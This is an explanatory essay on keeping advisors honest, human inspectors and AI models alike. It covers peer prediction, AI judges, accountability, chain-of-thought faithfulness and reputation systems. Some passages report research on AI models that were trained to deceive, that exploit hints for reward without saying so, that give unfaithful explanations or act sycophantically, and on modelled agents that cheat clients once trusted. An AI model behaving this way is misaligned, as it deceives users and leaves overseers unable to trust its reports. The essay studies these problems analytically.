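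One remedy is for someone, such as the homeowner's insurer, to pay the inspectors based on how often they agree about the same roof, minus how often their reports on different roofs match. Honest inspectors agree about the same roof 87% of the time and match on different roofs 56% of the time, so if the payment is $100 times the difference, each earns about $31 per roof. If both always say "sound", the two rates are equal and they earn nothing. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) proves that uninformative reports earn zero under a scheme of this type, though they remain an equilibrium. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) gets a similar result in a market, where traders after the first earn nothing in an uninformative equilibrium.

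Evidence that these payments work on people is mixed. Kong and colleagues describe an online experiment in which participants told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. But the task took almost no effort, and the experimenters hadn't told participants that honesty was an equilibrium.

### When the advisors share their mistakes

The remedy fails if advisors can agree by using something easier to see than rot. Suppose a third of the houses are old, and two AI advisors call a roof rotten whenever the house in the photograph looks old. They always agree about the same roof and give matching answers on different roofs 56% of the time, so they earn $44 per roof, compared with $31 for honest inspectors who look for rot. No scheme based only on their reports can determine whether they agree because both saw the damage or because both took the same shortcut.

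AI models may take the same shortcuts because companies train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers 71 models gave to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so unrelated advisors would also agree more often than chance. But more accurate models had more similar errors, even after allowing for whether the same company had made them. Replacing weak models with better ones may therefore make peer prediction less reliable.

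Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. That overstates how much the models share biases, because two forecasters who correctly give an event a 70% chance will make identical errors whether or not it happens. Spiro's figure for human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3, comes from other research.

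Peer prediction can still help against lies that other models don't share. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a small "expert" model to predict one model's answer, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The second model's reward is the increase in the log probability that the expert assigns to the first model's answer. The paper tests this on a model with 8 billion parameters that earlier training had made deceptive. Training on the peer-prediction rewards restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. The paper's theorem on honesty requires either that all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, or that the pool of models is large and diverse. The method can also reward shared errors, because a model that sincerely repeats one helps the expert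 predict the other models' answers.

### AI judges and later audits

Developers often have one AI model grade another's answers. Qiu and colleagues found that such judges did worse than random guessing when grading deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. A judge can also give higher marks to answers that resemble its own. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as an answer key for other models. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, particularly those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated better models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong.

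AI judges also prefer their own writing. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that links this preference causally to the judge's ability to recognise its own text. An AI advisor graded by a copy of itself therefore has an advantage unrelated to the quality of its advice.

The judge's instructions can also bias its grades. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using judges told to emphasise values such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than a model whose judges were told to play those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

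Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. In general, k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ are equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. The nine models had a correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges like them could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge's 71.8%, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. On two similar tests, the best judge beat the panel. People often disagree about these sentences too, so some of the "errors" are debatable,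 but a unanimous verdict from such a panel is clearly weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges.

A later audit can use better evidence. A specialist could lift some shingles a year after the advice and look at the wood underneath. Checking every roof this way would cost too much, but checking a random sample gives every advisor some reason to be careful. However, the original report may sway an auditor who reads it first, just as it may sway an AI judge, and an advisor can then earn more by writing persuasively than by being right.

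### Keeping advice away from its own grade

Under Della Penna's remedy, settlement factorization, published in July 2026, a report may influence the principal's decision but must not influence the label, which is the grade that determines the advisor's pay. If the homeowner consults three AI advisors, she can use all their reports to choose a repair. She then grades each advisor using evidence that its own report could not affect, such as a moisture reading, the other two reports, or the opinion of an inspector who hasn't seen the report. A separate AI judge isn't enough if it reads the report or a summary based on the report. Her choice of repair can still determine which results she sees, so she also needs one of the remedies from the previous section.

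Perfect separation may be too expensive, so Della Penna works out how much influence an honest advisor's incentives can withstand. Honesty remains the best policy if

m > D + 2Lε

The truthful margin, m, is the smallest amount of expected pay an advisor would lose by giving dishonest advice instead of honest advice if the label were completely protected. The interest in the decision, D, is the most the advisor could gain from outside the payment scheme, such as from a commission, by steering the principal. The label sensitivity, L, measures how strongly pay depends on the label. If pay has a fixed minimum and maximum, L is at most the difference between them.

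Leakage, ε, measures how far the actual grading process departs from the protected one once the decision is fixed. If a protected judge would approve a report 60% of the time and the actual judge approves it 75% of the time, the leakage is 0.15. It includes both the influence of the report and any fixed bias in the judge that an advisor could exploit. The factor of 2 is needed because leakage can lower the reward for honest advice and raise the reward for dishonest advice at the same time. Della Penna gives an example in which both effects reach their full size, so no smaller factor would always be safe.

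Suppose an advisor's pay runs from 0 to 1 (so L = 1), the margin is 0.3, and the interest in the decision is 0.05. With leakage of 0.10, the right-hand side of the condition is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, which is below the margin, so honesty is guaranteed. With leakage of 0.15, it is 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, which is above the margin, so honesty is no longer guaranteed. The advisor might still be honest, since the condition is sufficient but not always necessary.

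Raising the advisor's pay tenfold doesn't restore the guarantee. The margin rises to 3, but the sensitivity rises to 10, so the right-hand side becomes 0.05 + 3 = 3.05, which is still larger than the margin. Higher pay increases the rewards for honesty and for fooling the judge in the same proportion. A raise does help when the obstacle is an outside interest. If leakage is 0.10 and a commission raises D to 0.2, the condition fails at the original pay because the margin is 0.3 and the right-hand side is 0.4. After a tenfold raise, the condition holds because the margin is 3 and the right-hand side is 2.2.

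Random audits reduce the leakage itself. If the principal uses the protected label in a share p of cases, leakage falls to (1 − p)ε. In the failing example, auditing just over one case in six is enough to restore the guarantee. The advisor must not be able to predict or influence which cases the principal will audit.

Della Penna also shows why a principal should not pay every advisor in a group according to the quality of their joint decision. Suppose nine advisors observe the same yes-or-no fact, each is right 80% of the time, and the principal follows the majority. One false report rarely changes the majority, so if payment depends only on the decision and the true answer, an honest report earns an advisor at most about 0.05 more on average than a false one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Paying each advisor for agreeing with the majority of the other eight raises that difference to 0.56. This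 is a form of peer prediction, and the calculation assumes that the advisors' errors are independent, which is often untrue of AI models. Leaving out an advisor's own report also helps little if the same company controls several of the others.

These results are theorems, and Della Penna reports no measurements of leakage in a working system. The paper proposes showing a judge more and more of an advisor's report while holding the decision fixed, then tracking how quickly honest advice loses its lead. This test can establish only a minimum for leakage. To guarantee a maximum, the principal has to design the grading process so that no report can change the chance of any grade by more than a set factor, for instance by adding random noise. A factor of 1.14 would keep leakage low enough in the example above, provided the margin stayed at 0.3. But the noise also makes the grade less informative,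 which reduces the margin. Della Penna leaves the size of that reduction to future work.

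## Having to give reasons: accountability for process and for results

When no outcome can show whether the inspector's advice was good, the homeowner can still ask him to explain it. If he knows beforehand that she will ask, he has a reason to think harder, even if his fee is fixed. Psychologists have tested this effect in experiments since the 1970s. They usually define accountability as the expectation of having to justify one's beliefs or actions to others. Participants in these experiments often have little at stake beyond the listener's opinion of them.

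### When expecting to explain improves thinking

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on four controversies, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to defend them in a recorded conversation with another participant. The experimenters described that other participant as liberal or conservative, or gave no description. Everyone also wrote down their thoughts, either before or after committing to a position.

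People who knew the listener's views shifted their own views towards the listener's. Those who didn't know, and had not yet taken a position, thought in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections. For example, they might weigh the death penalty's power to deter murder against the risk of executing an innocent person, rather than simply call it barbaric. People who had already taken a position put most of their effort into defending it.

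A homeowner who wants careful advice should therefore tell the inspector in advance that she will ask for his reasons, and keep her own theory about the moss to herself. *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, a research review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999), supports similar advice. Accountability is most likely to encourage self-critical thinking when people learn of it before they form an opinion and don't know what the audience thinks. It also helps if they believe the audience cares about accuracy and about how they reached their judgment. *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's doctoral dissertation, describes an experiment in which expecting to justify a judgment made people less swayed by the evidence they saw first, but only if they knew before seeing any evidence that they would have to justify it.

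Few workplaces meet these conditions. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and added that people must respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify what they said before. *Do the Right Thing* put staff from several advertising agencies through a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, even if other information was more accurate. Paid advisors often face this temptation, because clients tend to reveal what they hope to hear. A chatbot that has read a profile of its user is in a similar position, and the previous section described how such profiles increase sycophancy.

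### Judging the method or the result

The homeowner can hold the inspector accountable for how he reached his advice or for how it turned out. Judging by results is unfair to an advisor who gave good advice but was unlucky. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe the same problem on a larger scale. Governments ask intelligence agencies to predict events that may be unpredictable, then blame them for both missed events and false alarms. The agencies learn to deflect blame with symbolic changes.

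Judging advisors by their process protects them from blame for bad luck, but it also rewards following procedure even when it doesn't improve the advice. An inspector can photograph every gutter and complete every line of a checklist without asking whether the checklist suits the roof. If the roof then leaks, he can defend himself by saying he followed standard practice.

Early experiments mostly favoured judging the process. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) had people make predictions from several clues. People held accountable for their process did better when each clue contributed separately to the result, but not in more complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depended on another.

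*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest test, from the fourth year of the Good Judgment Project's forecasting tournament. After 90 minutes of training, 1,850 forecasters were randomly assigned to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process or both. Over ten months, they could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. Half of the process score came from other trained forecasters, who rated the written reasons without seeing the forecast. The other half came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources.

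The table shows Brier scores for each group's average forecast, on the tournament's doubled scale. It also shows how often reading a forecaster's reasons led another person to change their own forecast.

| Forecasters answered for | Brier score | Readings that changed the reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Results | 0.28 | 8.2% |

The gap between the results and process groups was 0.23 standard deviations and widened over the season. It was smaller when Chang and colleagues compared individuals instead of group averages. The process group wrote more persuasive reasons, but readers who changed their forecasts after reading them gained no more accuracy than readers persuaded by other groups. Still, 85% of all such changes were improvements, so writing more persuasive reasons has some value. Forecasters accountable for both process and results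 wrote nearly as persuasively as the process group and, when compared as individuals, were about as accurate as the results group.

The same study partly fills a gap left by the tournament's earlier years, in which every group was held accountable. Forecasters who were not held accountable scored 0.41, worse than the 0.28 of a group held accountable for results. But the two groups were poorly matched, and the unaccountable forecasters received no feedback. They may have done worse because they could not learn from their mistakes rather than because they had less reason to try.

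Later work makes the choice between process and results look less important. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance (2022)*, a meta-analysis of nine experiments, found an overall difference of only 0.09 standard deviations in favour of judging results, which could be due to chance. Judging results worked better on complex tasks, by 0.48, and judging the process worked better on simple ones, by 0.96. But only three tasks counted as simple, and effects varied widely within both categories. The paper also seems to contain a copying error, because its list of experiments gives one trial of a computer simulation the same group sizes as Chang's tournament, 207 and 215, although the trial before it had only 90 participants.

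Sluga repeated de Langhe's experiment and found a much smaller advantage for judging people on their process. In another of Sluga's experiments, where people had to combine old information with new feedback, judging them on results worked slightly better. Sluga also reports that another team failed twice to reproduce an influential 1992 finding that managers who answer for their process put less money into a failing project. Overall, the differences Sluga found were small and as likely to favour one approach as the other. A principal who can score results therefore has little reason to ignore them, and asking for reasons as well seems to do little harm to accuracy. When nobody can score the results, the principal may have only the reasons to judge.

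### Whether an AI's reasons are its real reasons

A chatbot will give reasons for any answer, including a wrong one. According to a chapter published by the National Academies, accountability can change either what intelligence analysts say they think or how they actually think. The homeowner needs to know whether asking a chatbot for reasons improves its advice or only adds an explanation.

Language models solve many reasoning problems better if they first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, because they can use each step to produce the next. Asking a model for reasons before it answers can therefore improve the answer, much as warning the inspector in advance can. Asking afterwards may only produce a defence of the answer already given.

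Even reasoning that a model writes before its answer may leave out what decided the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reflects what influenced the answer. They often test this by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Suppose the homeowner adds that her neighbour blames the chimney, and the chatbot changes its diagnosis to the chimney. Its chain of thought is unfaithful if it cites only the shape of the stain and leaves out the neighbour's opinion.

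*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the least faithful model acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time and the most faithful 89.9%. When the hint encouraged agreement with the user, models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time on average. A model's training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did, which suggests that developers can improve faithfulness. Chen et al. (2025), which Young cites, found rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

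These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But a keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the texts models wrote while reasoning and only 28.6% of the final answers they gave users. A homeowner who reads only the answer would usually not learn that her neighbour's opinion had changed it.

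Training a model to get better results does not necessarily make its explanations more honest. Chen's team also studied models that had learned during training to exploit hints for a higher reward. The models' reasoning included any mention of this less than 2% of the time. The scoring rules described earlier can make a model's stated confidence more accurate, but they do not directly reward it for explaining where that confidence came from.

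Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, compare the reasoning a model produces before its verdict with the justification it gives alongside the verdict. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no agreed answer, then challenged both kinds of text. A model that argued from consequences, for instance, had to answer the standard objections to that kind of argument. Two AI judges graded the replies.

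Every model whose reasoning Henselmans and colleagues could grade defended that reasoning better than it defended its justification. In at least 20% of the dilemmas, each of these models also justified its verdict with a different kind of argument from the one it had used to reach the verdict. This mismatch shows that the justification is a poor guide to the reasoning, but it does not prove deception, because a person can honestly have two arguments for the same conclusion. Users often cannot read the reasoning itself. OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning, and the providers of the Claude and Gemini models in the study supplied only summaries.

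### Telling a model that it will have to answer for its advice

Promises of tips and threats of punishment had little overall effect on accuracy in the experiment described at the start. Telling a model that it is responsible is closer to what psychologists mean by accountability. *Audit Without Verification (2026)* tested GPT-4.1 Mini and a Claude model on deciding which cases to flag as problems. Some prompts made the model personally responsible, and others made responsibility collective. The researchers measured how well each model distinguished real problems from false alarms.

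In one set of cases, personal responsibility improved Claude's score by 2.8 to 9.6 percentage points, depending on the wording. GPT-4.1 Mini improved by 9.3 points with the most emphatic wording but by only about one point with the other two. With those two, it caught 4 to 5 points more of the real problems but also raised more false alarms. In a second set of cases, about documentation, personal responsibility lowered both models' scores by 3 to 6 points under every wording.

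Telling models to reveal what influenced them can make their answers worse. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations? (2026)*, models given this instruction acknowledged most hints, but their accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the share of cases in which a hint swayed them rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. The instruction may have drawn their attention to the hints. A homeowner who gave a chatbot the same instruction might learn more about what influenced it but get worse advice.

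In the previous section's experiment on sycophancy, however, telling a model to put accuracy first made it more accurate under pressure. The experiments used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that telling a model what to do works better than reminding it that somebody will judge the result.

### Reasons that someone can check

The homeowner can use a chatbot's reasons if she can check them, even when the chatbot made them up to support a recommendation it had already chosen. Suppose it recommends a $2,000 roof repair because it estimates a 35% chance of a leak that would do $10,000 of damage. The expected loss is $3,500, so the repair looks worthwhile. But if she knows that the room below is an empty garage and a leak would do only $4,000 of damage, the expected loss falls to $1,400 and she should leave the roof alone.

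For some problems, developers can make sure a model's stated reasoning is its real reasoning. Young describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which the model turns a question into a short computer program and running the program produces the answer. Anyone who can read the program can see exactly how the answer follows. The method doesn't suit open-ended questions, and someone still has to check the assumptions, because the program runs the same way on an invented damage figure as on a real one.

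Sources make an advisor's reasons easier to check. In the tournament's first three years, the number of links in a forecaster's written reasons was one of the habits that best predicted accuracy. Careful people may include more links, so requiring links may not make an advisor more careful. But a link to the shingle maker's warranty lets the homeowner check whether it runs for thirty years. An inspector who consults the chatbot can check more than the homeowner can, such as whether a moisture reading indicates rot.

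Checking the stated reasons will not reveal what the advisor left out. A sponsored booking assistant can truthfully say that the more expensive flight has more legroom without mentioning the commission. Kun describes a method researchers developed to detect discrimination by landlords and others. They send two applicants who differ in only one respect, such as ethnicity, and compare how the landlord treats them. A traveller can run a similar test by swapping the airlines' names and asking again. If the assistant still recommends the sponsored airline, which now has less legroom, legroom was not the deciding reason.

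*Position (2026)* proposes a similar test for chains of thought. The test changes the factors described as decisive in a model's reasoning and checks whether the model's answer changes accordingly. Developers could also reward models in training for passing this test. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)* finds that different measures of faithfulness are only partly related, so a model trained to pass one test may still fail another.

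This kind of test is easier to run on a chatbot than on a person. An inspector who sees the same roof twice will remember his first report and try to be consistent with it. A chatbot with its memory switched off starts each conversation afresh, so an auditor can change one detail at a time and repeat the question as often as needed.

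## Reputation and the problem of replaceable identities

An inspector has a reason to be careful even if nobody scores his forecasts or asks him to justify them. If the homeowner's roof leaks after he called it sound, she won't hire him again and she will warn her neighbours. This pressure works without a contract or a court, but only if he would lose more in future business than he gains by giving bad advice now.

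### When future business keeps an advisor honest

Suppose a roof inspector earns $10,000 a year from honest inspections. He values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, partly because he may fall ill or retire, so his discount factor is 0.9. His honest business is then worth $10,000/(1 − 0.9) = $100,000 to him. The local roofers offer him $60,000 to spend a year telling people with sound roofs to replace them. If he accepts, people will find out, and he will have to move to another town and start again under a new name.

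If that costs him five years of honest income, counting the year in which he cheats, cheating is worth

$60,000 + 0.9⁵ × $100,000 ≈ $119,000

and it pays him to accept. If it costs him ten years, cheating is worth about $95,000 and he does better to refuse. In general, honesty pays if

G < (1 − δⁿ)V

where G is the immediate gain from cheating, V is the value of the honest business, δ is the discount factor and n is the number of periods of income he loses. With these figures, he has to lose at least nine years.

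Reputation can fail even when nobody can change names. For an inspector near retirement, with a discount factor of 0.8, staying honest is worth only $50,000, so he gains by taking the $60,000 even if he never works again. Reputation also depends on customers finding out about the cheating, so it deters bad advice least when the advice is hardest to check. If there is only an even chance that they will find out, the younger inspector expects $60,000 + 0.5 × 0.9 × $100,000 = $105,000 from cheating, even though discovery would end his career.

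Early evidence from eBay suggests that people guard a valuable record. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, cite two studies in which negative comments lowered the prices that sellers could get, at least for some goods. They also heard from a buyer whose seller, after a mix-up, sent him more than the purchase price and asked him not to leave a negative comment. The buyer gained, but without his comment, later customers would not have learned about the mix-up.

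### How protecting a reputation distorts advice

Customers can't observe an inspector's ability or motives, so they infer both from what he tells them. He can therefore improve his reputation by changing what he says, even if that makes his advice worse.

One result is herding. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows that managers may protect their standing in the job market by copying other managers' investments and ignoring what they know themselves. The key assumption, explained in Moreno de Barreda's lecture slides *Reputational Herding* (2011), is that able people see parts of the same truth while the rest see unrelated noise. Agreement is therefore a sign of ability, and people who make the same mistake share the blame.

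Suppose half of all inspectors are able, but no inspector knows whether he is. Able inspectors all see the same signs on a given roof, and those signs are right 80% of the time. The signs other inspectors see are as random as a coin toss. Sound and rotten roofs are equally common. One inspector has called the homeowner's roof sound, and a second sees signs of rot. The homeowner assumes both inspectors report honestly, and she later learns the roof's true condition. The table shows how likely she then thinks it is that the second inspector is able.

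| Second inspector's report | Roof turns out sound | Roof turns out rotten | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rotten" | 13% | 53% | 33% |
| "Sound" | 65% | 46% | 56% |

The second inspector's own observation and the first inspector's report cancel out, so he thinks both conditions are equally likely. He still does much better by agreeing, because his reputation is left at 46% if both inspectors are wrong but at 13% if only he is. A homeowner who understands this learns nothing from the second report.

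An advisor may also lie to avoid looking biased. In Morris (2001), *Political Correctness*, the advisor wants exactly what the decision maker wants, but the decision maker suspects that the advisor might be biased. Suppose the homeowner knows that roofers pay half of the local inspectors to always recommend a new roof. If an honest inspector finds rot and reports it, she can't tell him from a bribed one. If he says the roof is sound, she will conclude that he is honest. Even if it then leaks, she will think he made a mistake, because a bribed inspector would have recommended a new roof. He may value her trust only because it will let him help her later, but if he values it enough, he will call every roof sound, and she will learn nothing about her roof from his report.

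Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, find a third distortion, in forecasters who want to seem well informed. Suppose the consensus is that the economy will grow by 2%, a forecaster's own research points to 4%, and the two deserve equal weight. Her honest forecast is 3%. Clients who assume she is honest will infer from this that her research pointed to 4%. But she expects growth of 3%, so she expects her research to look wrong by a full percentage point. If she publishes 2.5% instead, the same clients will infer that her research pointed to 3%, which is the growth she expects.

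Once clients expect this shading, they stop believing her exact figures. In equilibrium she can credibly tell them only whether her research points above or below the consensus. The inspector in Crawford and Sobel's model was just as vague, but that was because he wanted the homeowner to spend more. This forecaster doesn't care what her clients do, and shades her figures only because there is a public consensus to lean towards.

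### What professional forecasters do

Forecasters also compete for attention, and the earlier discussion of contests showed that competition rewards exaggeration. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) models this competition together with concern for reputation. Concern for reputation pulls forecasts towards the consensus and competition pushes them away from it, so forecasts are honest only if the two effects cancel out.

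They then fitted the model to 1,318 forecasts of US economic growth from *Business Week*'s annual survey between 1972 and 2004. Forecasters should have given their private information a weight of 0.13 but gave it 0.27, so on the whole they exaggerated. Competition could explain this, but so could overconfidence. The exaggeration would also look larger than it was if forecasters started from different views of the economy.

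The research on stock analysts that Marinovic and colleagues review is mixed. Two studies found that analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus, while another found signs of herding in their recommendations to buy or sell. Inexperienced analysts, who have yet to establish a reputation, tend to stay closer to the consensus. Analysts with a record of optimism also had better careers than equally accurate colleagues, probably because many of them worked for firms that profit when clients buy shares.

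Comparing anonymous forecasts with signed ones is a weak test of how reputation affects forecasters. Forecasts in the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's anonymous survey are more spread out than the signed forecasts in *Business Week*, as one would expect if signing a forecast makes people cautious. But according to people in the industry, forecasters often send anonymous surveys the figures they have already prepared for publication.

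A laboratory experiment can control what forecasters know and what their audience expects. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, examines both and finds that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, and when evaluators expected them to tell the truth. The incentive for forecasters to shade their reports therefore seems real, although other motives often outweigh it among working forecasters.

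### Whose reputation an AI advisor carries

When the advisor is a chatbot, the reputation at stake is mostly the provider's. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that language models already have reputations, built on benchmark scores and word of mouth, which strongly affect which models people use. It adds that benchmark scores can be a poor guide to performance on real work. A large provider can't easily abandon its name, and it has far more future business to lose than any inspector.

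However, a provider may give advice on recipes, computer code and roofs under one brand. Suppose its whole business is worth $10 billion and it can save $60 million by neglecting home-repair advice. If bad advice about roofs would drive away 1% of its business, neglect would cost it $100 million, so it has reason to take care. If bad advice would drive away only 0.5%, neglect would cost $50 million and be profitable. The provider's reputation protects a homeowner only to the extent that people like her, or people who hear about her, would take their other business elsewhere.

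Copying helps the homeowner because a chatbot may repeat the same mistake to thousands of people, which journalists and researchers can detect more easily than an inspector's mistakes scattered over a few hundred roofs. The provider may respond by protecting its reputation instead of improving its advice. If a mistake that every chatbot makes damages a brand less than a mistake made alone, the provider has the reason Scharfstein and Stein describe to train its model to give the conventional answer. A provider suspected of favouring sponsors also has the reason Morris describes to steer users away from a sponsor's product, even when it is the best one. The published work on reputation does not appear to include an experiment that measures either effect in AI providers.

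A brand's reputation can also rest on a model that has since been replaced, since an update may change the quality of the advice without changing the name. Small operators create the opposite problem. Anyone can build a roof-advice agent on somebody else's model, give it a name, and rename it when complaints arrive.

### Cheap pseudonyms

Friedman and Resnick wrote about people on the early internet who escaped a bad reputation by starting over elsewhere. One woman gained sympathy in an online support group by inventing an eating disorder. When the members found her out, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then another group. When last heard from, she was claiming to be dying of AIDS.

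In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets nothing. Someone who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the victim loses 1. Some members leave after each period and newcomers take their places. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

If names were permanent, members could cooperate with everyone except those who had just misbehaved, and almost nobody would misbehave. This fails when anyone can take a new name, because a cheat can return under one and be treated like any other newcomer. Members could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence, but in a large group somebody will soon cheat, out of malice or by mistake, and cooperation will collapse.

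In the arrangement that survives, newcomers cooperate with established members, who sometimes cheat them. If 10% of members leave each period, established members have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time to make changing names unattractive. The population then loses about 5% of what full cooperation would bring. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better when the population is large and people occasionally make mistakes. A later paper, *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms*, reaches a similar conclusion from an evolutionary model, in which people who cooperate selectively can withstand name-changers only if they seldom cooperate with strangers.

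On eBay, newcomers' dues were lower prices for sellers and slower shipping for buyers. A new AI advisor might have to charge less until it has a track record. Mathematically, discounts are better than small trial jobs, because a discount passes money to the customer, while restricting newcomers to small jobs leaves useful work undone. Both approaches disadvantage honest newcomers because others might cheat.

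An entry fee is simpler, but it has to be large enough to deter the richest cheat, and a fee that size keeps out honest people with less money. A company running a thousand roof-advice agents could easily afford a fee that would stop a retired roofer from offering a single agent. A bond that newcomers forfeit for misconduct costs honest members less, but someone everyone trusts has to decide what counts as misconduct.

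Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given community. The applicant proves who she is to an issuer, which signs her new pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone can sign a letter inside a sealed envelope if the envelope is lined with carbon paper. The issuer knows that she has a pseudonym but not which one. Others can then trust her without knowing her real name, because she can't get a second identifier after ruining the reputation of the first. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to the person or company in charge, since an agent can be copied any number of times. The limit would be weaker for companies than for people, because someone could form a new company to get another identifier.

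### When a good reputation makes cheating more tempting

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, apply these ideas to AI agents that sell services and handle clients' money. Their model describes a reputation by its level (how good the ratings are) and its maturity (how much evidence supports them). An agent with five perfect ratings has the same level as one with five thousand, but less maturity. Clients entrust more money to an agent as either rises, and a high level attracts more business when the record is mature.

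In each period, the agent, or whoever controls it, can either work honestly for a fee or steal part of the money in its care and restart with a poor reputation. An agent with a better reputation would lose more future business by stealing, but it also has more money to steal.

With the paper's settings restated in dollars, an agent with a perfect reputation handles $1,000 per period and earns a 6% fee. If it cheats, it can keep 70% of the money, but it then spends $50 to return to the market and restarts with 1% of the maximum business. The discount factor is 0.9. The table gives the value of working honestly and of cheating in the limiting case where honest work barely changes a reputation from one period to the next.

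| Money handled | Deposit | Value of honesty | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | None | $150 | $130 |
| $1,000 | None | $600 | $655 |
| $1,000 | $100 | $570 | $555 |

The agent with the modest reputation stays honest, while the one with the perfect reputation cheats. An agent can either steal 70 cents of each dollar in its care once, or keep earning a fee of 6 cents per dollar every period, which is worth only 60 cents at a discount factor of 0.9. Stealing therefore gains it 10 cents per dollar, and once it handles about $450, the total gain exceeds the cost of starting again under a new identity. With a discount factor of 0.95, the fees would be worth $1.20 per dollar, and a better reputation would make the agent more reliable.

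People have earned trust in order to exploit it. Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues (2025), in *ARMS*, recall the case of XZ Utils, a widely used free program for compressing files. A contributor did useful work on it, was promoted to co-maintainer, and used the position to insert a backdoor, which was discovered in March 2024. Requiring a longer record of good work would not have exposed this contributor, who did the work to gain trust.

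In the table's last row, the agent must post a deposit equal to 10% of the money it handles, which it loses if it cheats. The deposit is enough to keep the agent honest, but it lowers the value of honest work by $30 because the agent could have earned 3% per period on the money elsewhere. Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger deposit never increases the effort that agents who stay honest put into quality, and may reduce it, because attracting more business becomes worth less to them. They recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating, and suggest paying interest on it.

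Effort also depends on the agent's current reputation. An agent with excellent ratings has less to gain from improving them, so it tries no harder and may try less. A more mature record has the opposite effect, because good ratings bring in more business when plenty of evidence supports them.

The model also shows that an agent that cheats and keeps its name can be a bigger problem than one that has to take a new name. If a single bad rating is the only punishment, the agent keeps most of its long record and soon recovers. A market that strips proven cheats of their whole history usually deters more cheating.

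These results are theoretical, and Gatta and colleagues leave tests on real agent markets to future work. The results also fit an agent that manages savings better than one that only gives advice about roofs, because the roof-advice agent holds no money to steal. But a roof-advice agent with many trusting users could still make a similar one-off gain by selling its recommendations to a roofing company.

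### What agent registries record

Several projects aim to give AI agents lasting public records. One is ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. Gatta and colleagues describe its three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a permanent token, with a description of what the agent does and the blockchain address that controls it. The reputation registry holds public feedback from clients, and the validation registry holds other evidence, such as cryptographic proofs about how the agent runs.

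The ERC-8004 token identifies an agent but doesn't show which person or company would suffer if the agent cheated. An operator can abandon one token and register another, or run many at once. ERC-8004 also leaves each marketplace to decide how to combine feedback into a score. A companion proposal, ERC-8183, holds a client's payment until an evaluator approves the work. This protects clients when the evaluator can judge the work on delivery, for example by running a computer program, but errors in a roof report may not show until winter.

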